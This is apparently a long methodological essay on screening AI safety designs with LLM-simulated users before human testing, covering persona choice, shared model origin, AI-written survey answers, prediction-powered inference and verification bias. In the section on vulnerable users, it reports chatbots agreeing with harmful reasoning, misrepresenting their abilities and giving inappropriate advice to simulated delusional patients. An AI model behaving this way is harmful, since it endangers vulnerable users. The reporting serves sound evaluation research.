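Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, turned 15 human studies into 30 tests and ran them on 12 models with four kinds of persona. The models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100. The 11 tests of behaviour matter most for screening. Each recreates an experiment in which a change in circumstances, such as a privacy notice or a more casual web page, altered what people did.

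The score for these tests depends on how many times more common the behaviour is among simulated participants in the condition where people had shown more of it. Equal rates score 50, and a reversed effect scores less. Half of the 528 combinations of model, persona and test scored about 51.5 or less, which by the researchers' formula means the behaviour was at most 1.15 times as common, for example 46% against 40%. A screen that required a bigger difference would have dropped the condition in half of these combinations, although every original experiment had found an effect.

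The formula gives high scores to large effects in the right direction without comparing their size with the human effect, so a high score doesn't show that a simulator is accurate either. To score 95, a simulator has to make the behaviour 63 times as common in one condition as in the other. This is not a problem when simulators are used only to screen for the presence of an effect.

In one of the 11 experiments, people disclosed more sensitive information when they had explicit control over which of their survey answers would be published. Brandimarte and colleagues, who ran the experiment, called this the control paradox. In some simulator configurations, simulated participants given this control disclosed less. A company might well add such a control to a chatbot as a safeguard. If its safety team tested the control with one of these simulators, they would see disclosure fall, count the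 control as protection, and have no reason to test on people whether it increases disclosure.

Li and colleagues read a sample of the agents' explanations and found that agents often applied one rule in every situation, such as never sharing personal information. People are less consistent because they are usually doing something else and give privacy only as much thought as they can at the time.

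An effect could appear with one kind of persona and not with another. In a test of whether people disclose more when a page links to its privacy policy, Li and colleagues gave some agents a general description of their attitude to privacy, and 99 or 100 in every 100 of these agents gave false information, with or without the link. Other agents received a persona written for the situation being tested. All 100 of those gave false information without the link, but only 21 did with it, close to the human result.

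Personas written for the situation do not always help, and they failed badly on a test of the finding that people disclose more on a casual web page than on a professional-looking one. With plain demographic personas, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 76, which by the formula means disclosure was about 11 times as common on the casual page. With personas written for the situation, it scored 1, which means disclosure was nearly 50 times as common on the professional page. These personas had made the agents so suspicious that they distrusted an informal quiz.

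Li and colleagues could tell which persona was better because they knew the human result. A team testing a new privacy notice doesn't have that result, so its choice of persona traits partly determines whether the notice will appear to work. The team also can't rely on picking the most capable model. GPT-4.1 had the lowest average of the 12 models, at 50, while the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini scored 61, and giving GPT-5 more time to reason did not help.

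These tests were also fairly easy in one respect, because Li and colleagues took the 11 experiments from a well-known 2015 review of privacy research, and the models had probably read about many of them. But the agents chose among fixed options after reading a description, whereas people in many of the original experiments had real information to give away. This difference may explain some of the mismatch.

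### Customers who need help from an agent

Researchers can also use a screen to choose which tasks to test with real users. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent helps a customer, normally played by a language model, change or return orders in an online shop. GPT-4o was the agent throughout, and it also played the customer five times in each task. The researchers then selected 18 tasks, three at each of the six possible success rates from 0% to 100%, and about 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of them.

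The overall success rates were close, at 50% for the simulated customer (by design) and 45.2% for the American participants. But Americans succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulated customer had never succeeded, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five. A team that sent only the apparently hopeless tasks for human testing would have included the first group and skipped the second, although people found them almost equally hard.

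Part of that pattern is an artefact of selection, since a task that fails five times in a row may have done so by chance. If every true success rate were equally likely beforehand, tasks with no successes in five runs would have an average true success rate of 14%, and tasks with three successes would average 57%. Chance could therefore explain nearly half of the error on the hardest tasks, but little of the error on the moderate ones.

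The simulated customer also matched some groups of people much more closely than others. Among Americans, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The simulation was off by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second across the six levels of difficulty. Success fell to 33.4% for AAVE speakers aged 55 and over, though there were only 22 of them. Differences between the four countries were small and not statistically significant.

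Seshadri and colleagues compared every group with the same generic customer, so they did not test whether a persona that speaks a dialect would have revealed the gap in service. They did show that the usual way of running this benchmark can't reveal the gap, because it produces only one success rate.

Conversations with simulated customers and with people also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was at fault. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. The user alone was at fault in 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. People misunderstood instructions or carried out only part of them, while simulated customers mostly followed them closely. Simulated customers were also more polite, using words such as "please" or "thank you" in 39% of their turns, compared with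 20% for people. A safeguard that helps confused customers, such as repeating the request back to them, would have fewer mistakes to prevent in the simulation, so it could easily fail the screen.

Replacing only the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to nine points, from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team that upgraded its simulator between two rounds of tests could mistake the difference for an improvement in its agent.

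### Headlines rewritten by the model that judges them

In the persuasion study, *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026), OpenAI's o3-mini edited ten opinion headlines and their subheadings from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news outlet. In the first experiment, the model replaced emotive words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism". In the second, it reframed the same headlines in a style meant to seem fair to conservatives.

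In each experiment, 176 Republicans rated the headlines, each in either its original or edited form. The second experiment also included 172 Democrats. Feroz and Kunst then used o3-mini to simulate the participants. Each simulated participant had the age, gender, race and attitudes of a real one and saw the same versions of the headlines. The table shows how many points the edits moved Republicans' average ratings on a seven-point scale.

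| Edit and outcome | Real Republicans | Simulated Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Milder words: less perceived bias | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.44 |
| Milder words: more trust | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.27 |
| Reframing: less perceived bias | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| Reframing: more trust | 0.37 | 0.54 |

A screen that kept every edit with a simulated effect on trust of at least 0.2 would have kept both edits, and the milder wording would have been a false positive. If the screen could keep only one edit, it would have correctly chosen reframing, which ranked first in both people and simulation. As in the simulated social science experiments, the inflated effects made a threshold less reliable than a ranking.

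The false negative in this study comes from a side effect that some models wrongly predicted. Feroz and Kunst repeated the simulation with five other OpenAI models, and three of the six (o3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) predicted that reframing would backfire among liberals. It did not backfire in people, and Democrats' trust rose slightly, by 0.16 points. A team using one of those three models might have dropped the only edit that worked, because it seemed to drive away the outlet's own readers.

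The simulation was also wrong about which readers respond most to reframing. Among real participants, reframing raised trust most in those who distrusted the media, by 0.36 points, compared with 0.17 in those who trusted it. Among simulated Republicans, the effect instead grew with trust in the media, from 0.39 points at low trust to 0.70 at high trust. A team using the simulation to choose whom to recruit would have sought the readers least likely to respond to reframing.

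Since o3-mini wrote the edits, it may have rated them highly because they matched the kind of neutral language it produces. Its instructions were to tone down loaded words, and the simulated readers may have detected this change. A separate group of 100 conservatives who saw both versions side by side also detected it, rating the milder version as less biased by about four points out of 100. Those who saw only one version, as readers normally do, showed no significant difference.

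Authorship can't be the whole explanation, because all six models, including the five that had not written the milder wording, responded to it on every outcome. The effect on perceived bias ranged from 0.24 to 0.44 points across the models. o3-mini was at the top of that range, as would be expected if it favoured its own work. But in the second experiment, GPT-5 exaggerated most on three of the four outcomes. Because every model came from OpenAI, the study can't separate a preference for the company's own style from a weakness that all language models share.

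Separating them would require edits written by models from two developers, simulated readers from both, and real readers. If each simulator exaggerated the effect of edits by its own developer's model more than the effect of edits by the other's, shared authorship would be the likely cause. The answer matters to any team that has one model draft 200 warnings and then rank them, particularly if people wrote some of the competing warnings.

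### Conversations with vulnerable users

Some hazards cannot be tested directly on people. For example, an ethics board is unlikely to let researchers recruit people with delusions and give them a chatbot that might agree with those delusions. Psychologists have instead played such users themselves, as Nicholls and colleagues did in a 2026 study of how chatbots respond to delusional beliefs.

Li, Narang and colleagues (2026), in *SimAI*, tried to automate that role, starting from 516 published psychotherapy cases. One model, the Observer, turns a description of a patient into a diagram of causes. For example, anxiety might lead to avoidance, which leads to more anxiety. A second model, the Actor, plays the patient according to the diagram. In training, the Observer redraws the diagram from the Actor's conversation alone, and the Actor learns to produce conversations from which the Observer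 can recover the original diagram.

The researchers ran 42 of these simulated users through long conversations with three chatbots and scored the replies with Nicholls and colleagues' method. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest risk score, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and then GPT-4o. The chatbots gave inappropriate advice, misrepresented what they could do, and agreed with harmful reasoning. The researchers report that these failures mirror those that experts had found by role-play, but the comparison is qualitative and does not show how many of the failures found by experts the simulation missed.

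The evidence that the simulated users are realistic comes from 30 mental health professionals and trainees. Each invented a patient with a condition they knew, then spent about 15 minutes interviewing each of four competing simulators playing that patient. SimAI had the highest average score on four of six questions, including 4.60 out of 5 for authenticity. It scored lower than the best alternative on the other two, which were staying in role (3.87 against 4.47) and presenting a realistic challenge to the counsellor (3.63 against 3.90).

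These ratings measure whether a simulated patient is convincing, which is enough for training a student to conduct interviews. For screening, researchers need to know whether a real person in that state would have said the same thing to a chatbot, and the ratings can't show this because no real patients took part. The training method can't show it either, because it checks the Actor against the Observer's diagram, which may be wrong. Li, Narang and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

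Nobody knows whether a screen built on SimAI would keep the right conditions. Expert role-play is the best available benchmark, but experts are also simulating patients, and they and the models may have learned how patients behave from the same case reports.

A safety team can still use the failures that the simulation finds. If a chatbot encourages a simulated user to act on a delusion, a clinician can read the reply and judge it dangerous, whether or not the user was realistic. A result with no failures is much less useful, because the chatbot may be safe or the 42 simulated users may never have said what would trigger a dangerous reply. Dropping a chatbot design from further expert testing because of such a result would be a mistake.

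### Simulating first and testing people afterwards

When hazards are milder, researchers can run simulations first and then study people. Ibrahim and colleagues did so in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), which measures how often chatbots behave as if they were human. A model played the user in hundreds of five-turn conversations with each of four AI systems, across eight scenarios. Three other models then checked the replies for 13 kinds of humanlike behaviour, and a simple count measured a 14th, the use of first-person pronouns.

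Afterwards, 1,101 people talked to either a highly humanlike system or a minimally humanlike one. This tested whether people see a system as more humanlike when it shows more of the behaviours counted in the simulation.

The choice of systems is the most useful part of this design for anyone building a screen. Ibrahim and colleagues included a minimal, low-scoring version that a screen would normally have dropped. People could therefore contradict the simulation in both directions, for example by finding the minimal version just as humanlike.

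The design leaves two gaps. Two extreme versions are easy to tell apart, so success with them is weak evidence that the measure can rank four similar commercial systems. The researchers also ran the human study only once, while the automated part runs again for each new system. If a later system seems human in a way not on the list of behaviours, the evaluation will give it a low score, and there will be no human data to correct it with.

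### When the simulator and the tested system share an origin

Studies commonly use one model on both sides of a test, and Feroz and Kunst's headlines are a clear case. Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o to act as the agent, play the customer and set the difficulty of the tasks. In SimAI, GPT-5 expanded the patient cases and produced the diagrams the Observer learned from. A version of GPT-4o played the therapist during the Actor's training, and GPT-4o was then one of the three chatbots tested.

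If the chatbot in the warning study makes its own mistakes instead of repeating planted ones, and the simulator runs on the same model, the simulated participants will tend to hold the same false beliefs. When warned to check an answer, they check it against those beliefs and submit it anyway. The warning appears useless, although a person who looked the answer up would have found the mistake. Planting the mistakes avoids this, but then the simulated participants may already know the right answers.

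Shared errors also make a second check less useful. Suppose a simulated user fails to react to 20% of a chatbot's manipulative remarks, and an AI judge that reads the conversation overlooks 20%. Only 4% of the remarks escape both if their errors are independent, but 20% do if they miss the same remarks.

Agreement between related models can easily be mistaken for reliability. In Seshadri and colleagues' test, the GPT-4o agent's success rate varied least from run to run when GPT-4o also played the customer, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points compared with 1.9 to 3.5 for other models. They suggest that closer alignment between agent and customer makes results more stable. That may be so, but results can also be stable because two copies of one model share the same misunderstanding every time.

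There is still little direct evidence that shared origin distorts results, and some results count against a simple version of the worry. GPT-4o did worst in the SimAI test even though it was used in building the simulator. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated customers with one large Qwen3 model as both the agent and the judge. Four of the six models playing customers were also Qwen3, so the setup could easily have favoured them. With ordinary prompts on the retail tasks, however, the judge gave a Mistral model 76.6 for its behaviour and the large Qwen3 model 73.1. On the airline tasks, the agent succeeded 36% to 47% of the time with Qwen3 customers and about 45% with the other two. Zheng and colleagues also report that the judge's scores agreed well with those of human experts.

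None of this tests for a shared blind spot, where both models miss the same thing rather than one favoring the other. The easiest precaution is to use at least one simulator from a developer with no connection to the tested system, and to look closely at any condition on which the related and unrelated simulators disagree. This helps only partly, because unrelated models can also share an error, as all five did in Shao and colleagues' climate experiment.

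### AI-written answers in the human sample

The protection that screening offers depends on the final test having human participants. Participants in online studies work unsupervised for small payments, and some could have an AI agent fill in the survey. To guard against this, Feroz and Kunst accepted only Prolific users with an approval rate of at least 99% and between 50 and 10,000 completed tasks.

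If a share c of the answers comes from a model, the study measures a mixture:

measured effect = (1 − c) × human effect + c × simulated effect

In the first headline experiment, milder words lowered perceived bias by 0.09 points in people and 0.44 in the simulation. If a fifth of the participants had handed the task to a model like o3-mini, the measured effect would have been 0.16. With the same margin of error, that effect would have been more than two standard errors from zero and counted as significant, so the human study would have seemed to confirm the simulator's false positive.

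Contamination can also hide real effects. If a warning has an effect of d = 0.2 on people and none on models, and a fifth of the answers are AI-written, the measured effect falls to 0.16. A study with 393 participants per condition would then have 61% power instead of 80%, and would need about 614 per condition to get back to 80%. The loss is greatest for treatments whose effects a simulator fails to reproduce, so a contaminated human test meant to catch effects that the simulated screen missed would tend to miss them too.

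AI agents in the human panel also make the simulator look more accurate than it is, because the validation study then partly compares the simulator with itself. If the agents and the simulator run on related models, the panel's answers will match the simulator's more closely as the share of agents grows.

Filters like Feroz and Kunst's reduce the risk but can't establish who wrote an answer, because a participant with a long, clean record can start using an agent at any time. They also limit the sample to experienced survey-takers, who Feroz and Kunst say are highly familiar with research and may respond differently from other people. Supervised sessions cost more, but they may be worth it for the few comparisons that will determine whether a team trusts its simulator.

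## Combining simulations with a small human pilot

A team can use answers from a few dozen or a few hundred real participants to improve its simulation, either by multiplying the simulated effects by a correction factor (rescaling) or by fine-tuning the model on the pilot data. Alternatively, it can leave the simulated answers unchanged and use the human answers to remove the simulation's bias from the final estimate, as prediction-powered inference (PPI) does.

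### Rescaling the effects

To find the factor, the team simulates experiments that already have human results and compares the two sets of effects. GPT-4's effects in the 70 survey experiments were about twice the human ones, so the factor there is about 0.5. In Shao and colleagues' reanalysis, a single factor for each study removed most of the error. Other studies need the opposite correction. Simulations of the headline tests recovered 39% of the human effect, a figure that Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* also reports, so the factor there is about 2.6. Taking the factor from the wrong kind of study could easily make a team's estimates worse.

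The team can also fit the correction to individual answers from its own pilot. Hullman and colleagues describe fitting a straight line, human answer = α + β × simulated answer, and applying it to every simulated average. When the team subtracts the control group's corrected average from a warning design's, α cancels, leaving the simulated effect multiplied by β.

This version can distort estimates of treatment effects, because β is fitted to differences between people. If simulated and human answers have the same spread but correlate at only 0.3, β is 0.3, and a simulated effect of 0.2 that was exactly right would shrink to 0.06. A team that wants to correct effects should fit β to effects instead, which requires human results from many conditions.

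Rescaling can't correct a simulated effect of zero. For example, if the simulator doesn't respond to a locked Submit button, multiplying the simulated effect by any factor still gives zero.

### Fine-tuning on a few dozen people

In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model can learn from a very small pilot. They took a South Korean survey in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of 36 true and false claims about COVID-19, used 74 of the respondents as the pilot, and predicted the other respondents' ratings. One score measured how well the predictions identified the people who were good at telling true claims from false ones.

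Predicted and actual skill correlated at 0.17 when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write its answers as text, and at 0.37 when they added a layer that chose among the answer options directly. The best prompt without pilot data reached 0.31, so data from the 74 people improved the correlation only slightly. The survey had no treatment, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning on pilot data helps a model predict treatment effects.

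### How PPI works

PPI needs three averages. For a single condition, the estimate is:

estimate = Ȳ − λ × (F − G)

- Ȳ is the average answer of the n people in the pilot.
- F is the average simulated answer for those same n people.
- G is the average simulated answer for a much larger number, N, of other people from the same population.
- λ (lambda) is the tuning weight, usually between 0 and 1.

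Suppose 50 people in the control condition submit an average of 4.0 wrong answers. The team builds a persona for each of them, and the simulated versions average 3.0. Simulated versions of 5,000 other people average 3.4. The simulations suggest that the people in the pilot, by chance, make fewer mistakes than average. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 4.0 − 0.5 × (3.0 − 3.4), or 4.2.

The simulator in this example makes the pilot participants too careful by one wrong answer. This does no harm, because an error that affects everyone equally appears in both F and G and cancels. The method uses the simulator only to estimate how the pilot sample differs from the population.

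The tuning weight in prediction-powered inference (PPI) controls how much the estimate relies on the simulation. At 0, the estimate is the average of the human answers. At 1, it also includes the full difference between the simulated average for the larger sample and the simulated average for the pilot participants. Software normally chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise, which is close to 0 when the simulated answers are poor predictors of individual people's answers. With a well-chosen weight and enough human data, PPI should be at least as precise as the human answers alone.

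PPI requires that the people in the pilot and the larger group come from the same population, and that the model has not learned from the pilot answers. Choi and colleagues show that when a model has memorised the pilot, it reproduces the answers exactly, so F equals Ȳ, λ comes out at 1, and the estimate reduces to G, the raw simulation. A team that wants to both fine-tune the model and correct its estimates therefore has to split its human data between the two.

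Answers must also be independent unless the software accounts for grouping. In simulations reported in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), ordinary PPI intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 30% of the time in most of the clustered designs tested. A team would risk this error if it treated one participant's ten quiz answers as if they came from ten people.

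### Effective sample size

The usual way to express the benefit is the effective sample size, the number of human participants that would give the same precision without any simulation. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives a formula that depends on the correlation, ρ, between simulated and human answers:

effective sample size = 1 / (ρ²/N + (1 − ρ²)/n)

As N grows, the first term disappears and the effective sample size approaches n / (1 − ρ²). Simulating more people can't raise it above this limit. The table applies the limit to the warning study, which needs 393 people per arm without simulation. The saving is for five designs and a control, at $10 per person.

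| Correlation between simulated and human answers | People needed per arm | Saving in the six-arm study |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 377 | $960 |
| 0.35 | 345 | $2,880 |
| 0.5 | 295 | $5,880 |
| 0.7 | 200 | $11,580 |

Digital twins have typically correlated at about 0.2 with the people they copied, so the saving might not cover the staff time. To replace a quarter of the participants, the team would need a correlation of at least 0.5, however many people it simulated. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) makes the general point that a small positive correlation may be too weak to replace a chosen share of a human sample.

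Worked examples tend to assume better simulators. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) assumes a correlation of 0.7 and reduces a two-condition study from 175 people per condition to 91. In *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) show how to divide a $5,000 budget when each person costs $5 and each prediction costs one cent. The split they calculate with their software is 970 people plus simulated predictions for 7,500 more, which is about as precise as 1,900 people alone. But they generated the example data themselves, with correlations of roughly 0.64 and 0.77 in the two conditions.

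### The gains researchers have measured

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) proposed treating human answers as the gold standard and simulated answers as extra observations that may or may not be informative. It showed how to calculate the effective sample size of such a study and choose the cheapest mixture of people and predictions. Hullman and colleagues report that when the method combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, the result was worth at most 11,275 human decisions. That is a gain of at most about 13%, so it took at least 78 simulated decisions to add as much precision as one human decision. By the formula above, the correlation was about 0.35 at best.

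Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, found similar gains with much smaller samples. They simulated answers to one question about diet and two about economics and politics from large American surveys, using two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning. Without correction, the average error of each method was between 35% and 86% of the true value. Correcting with 100 human answers reduced it to between 3% and 5%.

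Most of that improvement came from asking 100 people. The tuning weights averaged 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 on the three questions, so the corrected estimates were close to the plain human averages. The simulation itself increased the effective sample size by an average of 1% to 7%, depending on the method, and by 14% in the best case. When the researchers fixed the weight at 1 instead of tuning it, the effective sample size fell by 32% to 43% on average.

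Choi and colleagues' corrected estimates also followed the pilot data. Their four prompts gave the false claims average ratings between 1.77 and 2.06, and after correction all four gave 2.11 or 2.12. The true figure was 2.04. PPI made the worst prompt's estimate more accurate and the best prompts' estimates slightly less accurate, which can happen in any single sample.

Krsteski and colleagues also tested how to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning and correction. The error was smallest when they used 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Using more for fine-tuning improved precision but increased the error, and the results became less certain. A correction for the whole sample can also increase the error for some groups within it. In the diet survey, it reduced the error for six of seven groups but raised it from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

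### Two vaccination trials

These studies measured answers and decisions, but screening requires treatment effects. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, which Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues completed in December 2026, is the most direct test of whether a model can learn from a pilot how people respond to a treatment. It used two field experiments on COVID-19 vaccination in which official records showed who had been vaccinated.

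The Ghanaian trial covered 3,075 people in 234 villages. Participants in each village saw a video with a placebo message, a health message, or an offer of about $3 or $10 for getting vaccinated. The Swedish trial assigned 8,286 adults to a control group, a payment of about $24, one of three behavioural nudges, or a condition without reminders.

Batistoni and colleagues tested five models as released: GPT-4o and two sizes each of the open models OLMo 2 and Qwen3. They also trained the four open models in three ways: on 87,680 records from other vaccination experiments and surveys, on a pilot of 20% of the trial, or on the other records and then the pilot. They set aside another 20% of each trial for the PPI correction and tested the models on the remaining 60%.

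The simulations were unusable without the pilot. The open models' estimates of vaccination rates were off by up to 75 percentage points in Sweden and 57 in Ghana. The payment raised vaccination by 4.7 points in the Swedish test group, but the four models trained on other studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

Training the models on the pilot corrected their predicted rates. More than 80% of these rates fell within the sampling error of the human figures, but so did most of the rates taken directly from the pilot. The predicted effects also followed the pilot, including its chance errors. In the Swedish pilot, the vaccination rate was only 1.6 points higher with the payment than without it, and the models trained on the pilot alone predicted an effect of 1.6 to 2.8 points.

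In Ghana, the models had mostly learned which pilot villages had high vaccination rates. The prompt named the village, and differences between villages explained at least 96% of the variation in the models' predictions. This was of little use in villages outside the pilot, where the models predicted that the smaller payment would raise vaccination by 1.8 to 6.6 points. The pilot estimate was 22.4 points, and the effect in the test group was 13.3.

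The table gives the typical error in the predicted effects, in percentage points. Ranges are across the four open models.

| Forecast | Sweden | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Models as released | 2.3–24.7 | 2.0–44.5 |
| Trained on other studies | 8.0–19.1 | 1.1–22.1 |
| Trained on the pilot | 2.3–3.0 | 6.1–13.3 |
| Trained on other studies, then the pilot | 1.3–3.3 | 3.8–8.3 |
| The pilot's own estimates, no model | 1.7 | 11.9 |
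| No effect in any condition | 2.3 | 10.2 |

Some trained models did better than a forecast of no effect, but not by enough to rule out chance. The human results were so noisy that even a perfect forecast could have shown an error of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana. The models may therefore have learned something about the treatments, but a close match to a trial of this size is no evidence that they did. The two smallest errors in Ghana, 1.1 and 2.0, came from a Qwen3 model whose training data may have included the published results.

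The Swedish predictions can also be used to check how well the models would screen treatments. If a team had kept only the treatment with the largest predicted effect, three of the four models trained on the pilot alone would have led it to choose the condition without reminders, where vaccination fell by 2.1 points in the test group. The fourth predicted a tie between the payment and a nudge. All four models trained on other studies and then on the pilot would have led the team to choose the payment, which was the right choice. But the pilot's own estimates also ranked the payment first, so the team would have gained nothing by training a model. Many of the differences between treatments were a fraction of a point, so the rankings could easily change with another pilot.

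PPI did improve precision in Sweden, where predictions from the models trained on the pilot raised the effective sample size by 6% to 15%. The largest gain was equivalent to adding about 250 people to a sample of 1,657. Nearly all of the useful information came from four questions about attitudes to vaccination in the Swedish questionnaire. An ordinary logistic regression on the same four answers came within three percentage points of the best model's gain for every treatment. In Ghana, where the questionnaire had no such questions, no gain was distinguishable from zero.

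The gain depended on the correlation and hardly at all on how the predictions were made. Batistoni and colleagues could predict the gain almost exactly with the formula 1 / (1 − 0.75ρ²), where ρ is the correlation that remains after the adjustments already in the trial's own analysis, and 0.75 reflects the sizes of the two human samples. GPT-4o's predicted vaccination rates were far off, but its predictions still produced gains of 6% to 11% because they ranked people fairly well and the correction removed the error in the overall rate.

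The gains also depended on using each person's predicted probability of vaccination. When the researchers replaced the probability with a simulated yes or no, the average gain for the pilot-trained models fell from 10% to 2%. Most silicon samples consist of single answers like these, so a team planning to use PPI should record probabilities or average many runs per persona.

Changing the human sample would have helped far more in Ghana. The answers set aside for the correction came from 45 whole villages. Spreading the same number of people across all the available villages would have reduced the standard error by 31% to 41%, about as much as recruiting 2.7 times as many people from whole villages.

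All five models are at least a year old, and the trials cover only one behaviour. A current model given interviews or other detailed text might well predict individuals better. That would raise the gain from PPI, but it wouldn't make a pilot's estimate of a treatment effect less noisy.

### Why PPI cannot rescue a dropped design

According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), prediction-powered inference requires, among other data, a sample with both real outcomes and predictions. An experiment needs such a sample for each condition. Van Loon and Kanopka's estimators adjust the average human outcome in each condition, using a separate tuning weight for each if the simulator predicts some conditions better than others. These estimators cannot be used for the 15 designs that the team dropped, because those designs have no human average to adjust.

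Correcting a dropped design by the error measured in the control, where the team has human data, would leave the design's simulated effect unchanged. For example, if simulated participants in the control submit 0.6 too few wrong answers, adding 0.6 to both the control and the dropped design does not change the difference between them. The team could instead rescale the simulated effect by an average correction from the five tested designs, but an effect of zero would stay at zero. Adding the average error of the notices would assume that people respond to a locked button as they do to a notice.

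When the arm includes human data, PPI can still estimate an effect that the simulator misses, because the effect comes from the human data. Suppose people submit 4.0 wrong answers in the control and 3.5 with the locked button, while simulated participants submit 3.4 in both. If the simulated participants in the pilot have the same average as those in the larger group, the correction is zero and the estimated effect is the human difference, 0.5.

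### A thin pilot in every arm

The obvious remedy is to test every design on a few human participants. With 50 people in each of the 21 arms, the pilot costs $10,500. Testing the best five designs on new participants afterwards costs another $23,580, for a total of $34,080, compared with $82,530 for the full study. If the designs were hazards, the pilot would expose 1,000 people to them, compared with 7,860 in the full study.

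With 50 people per arm, the standard error of d is √(2/50), or 0.2, which is as large as the effect the team is looking for. The pilot's estimates are therefore too noisy for choosing the main study's sample size, but they can still help rank designs. If four of the 20 designs have an effect of 0.2 and the rest have none, the five with the best pilot results will include between two and three of the four on average. A simulator whose effects correlated at about 0.5 with the true ones would do roughly as well for much less money. Unlike the simulator's errors, though, the pilot's are random, so an interruption that works is as likely to be selected as a notice that works.

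PPI would barely sharpen this pilot. At a correlation of 0.3, it would reduce the standard error from 0.20 to 0.19.

The team could therefore combine the pilot with the rescaled simulated effects. The standard method weights each estimate by one divided by its squared standard error. Suppose past studies suggest that the rescaled simulation is usually within 0.1 of the truth, and the team treats 0.1 as its standard error. The human result, with a standard error of 0.2, gets a weight of 1/0.2², or 25, and the simulated one gets 1/0.1², or 100, so the simulation counts four times as much.

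Now suppose the locked button has an effect of 0.4 in the pilot and zero in the simulation:

combined effect = (25 × 0.4 + 100 × 0) / 125 = 0.08

The combined estimate is well below the team's minimum of 0.2, so the team drops the design. The only people who tried the locked button relied less on wrong answers, but the simulated results outweighed theirs. The combined estimate's standard error of 0.09 also makes it look more reliable than either source.

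The arithmetic is correct if the simulation is accurate to within 0.1 for this kind of treatment. But the team got that figure from notices, and the simulator has never predicted the effect of an interruption. The next table shows how the result changes with the error the team assumes.

| Assumed error of the simulated effect | Weight on the simulation | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.08 |
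| 0.2 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.32 |
| Unknown | 0% | 0.40 |

The weight given to a simulated effect should therefore depend on how much human evidence the team has for that kind of treatment. For a reworded notice, dozens of published experiments may support assuming an error of 0.1. If only a few loosely similar treatments have been studied, 0.2 or 0.4 is easier to defend. If nobody has tested the treatment on people, the team has no basis for estimating the error and should give the simulated effect no weight when deciding whether to drop the treatment.

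Even if the team gives the simulation no weight, it should expect the true effect to be smaller than 0.4, because a result that high from 50 people is probably partly luck. It can allow for this by pulling every pilot result towards the average for all the designs, which leaves their order unchanged. With an average of 0.05 and the same 80% weight on that average, the locked button's 0.4 becomes 0.12 and the weaker design's 0.2 becomes 0.08.

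Pulling each pilot result towards its own simulated effect can reverse the order of the results. A notice with an effect of 0.2 in both the pilot and the simulation would stay at 0.2 and rank above the locked button, which would fall to 0.08 even though its effect in the pilot was twice as large as the notice's.

A gap as large as the locked button's could occur by chance, so it doesn't prove that the simulation has a blind spot. If both standard errors are right, the simulated and human estimates will differ by at least 0.4 about 7% of the time, so the team should expect one or two such gaps among 20 designs. Recruiting another 100 people for the locked button and 100 for the control would cost $2,000. Combined with the pilot data, their results would reduce the standard error of the human estimate to about 0.12, enough for the team to decide without the simulation.

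## Checking the screen for missed effects

After the human study, the team can count the useless designs that the screen kept, but not the working designs among the 15 it dropped.

This can make the screen worse over time. The team sees only the mistakes where a useless design passed, so it has a reason to make the cut-off stricter, which drops more designs that work.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when they judge a cheap test against a definitive one, such as a biopsy, but perform the biopsy only on patients whose cheap test was positive. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The cheap test is positive for 60 of them and for 90 healthy people, so doctors perform 150 biopsies and find 60 cases. Every confirmed case had a positive cheap test, so the test appears to catch every case, although it missed 40.

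In a screen, the simulation serves as the cheap test and the human study as the biopsy. Some of the 40 missed patients will get sicker and return to their doctors, who may then discover the mistake. If the simulation misses an effect of a warning design, researchers won't test that design on people, and they have no similar way to discover the mistake later.

The kept designs also give a poor estimate of how well the simulator ranks designs, because they all have high simulated scores. If simulated and true effects correlate at 0.5 across a large pool of candidates, they correlate at only about 0.27 within the quarter with the highest simulated scores. A team that looked only at its kept designs would underestimate how well the simulator ranks designs and would still find none of the real effects it missed.

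### The random audit

Doctors can correct the bias by biopsying a few randomly chosen patients who tested negative. Similarly, the team can audit the screen by testing a few randomly chosen dropped designs on people.

Suppose two of the 15 dropped designs work, and the team audits three of the 15. If those three join the main study and share its control group, they need 3 × 393 = 1,179 more participants, which cost $11,790. The audit reduces the screen's savings from 71% to 57% of the cost of the full study.

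There is a 34% chance that the three include one working design and a 3% chance that they include both. With 80% power for each design, the chance of detecting at least one is:

0.34 × 0.80 + 0.03 × 0.96 = 0.30

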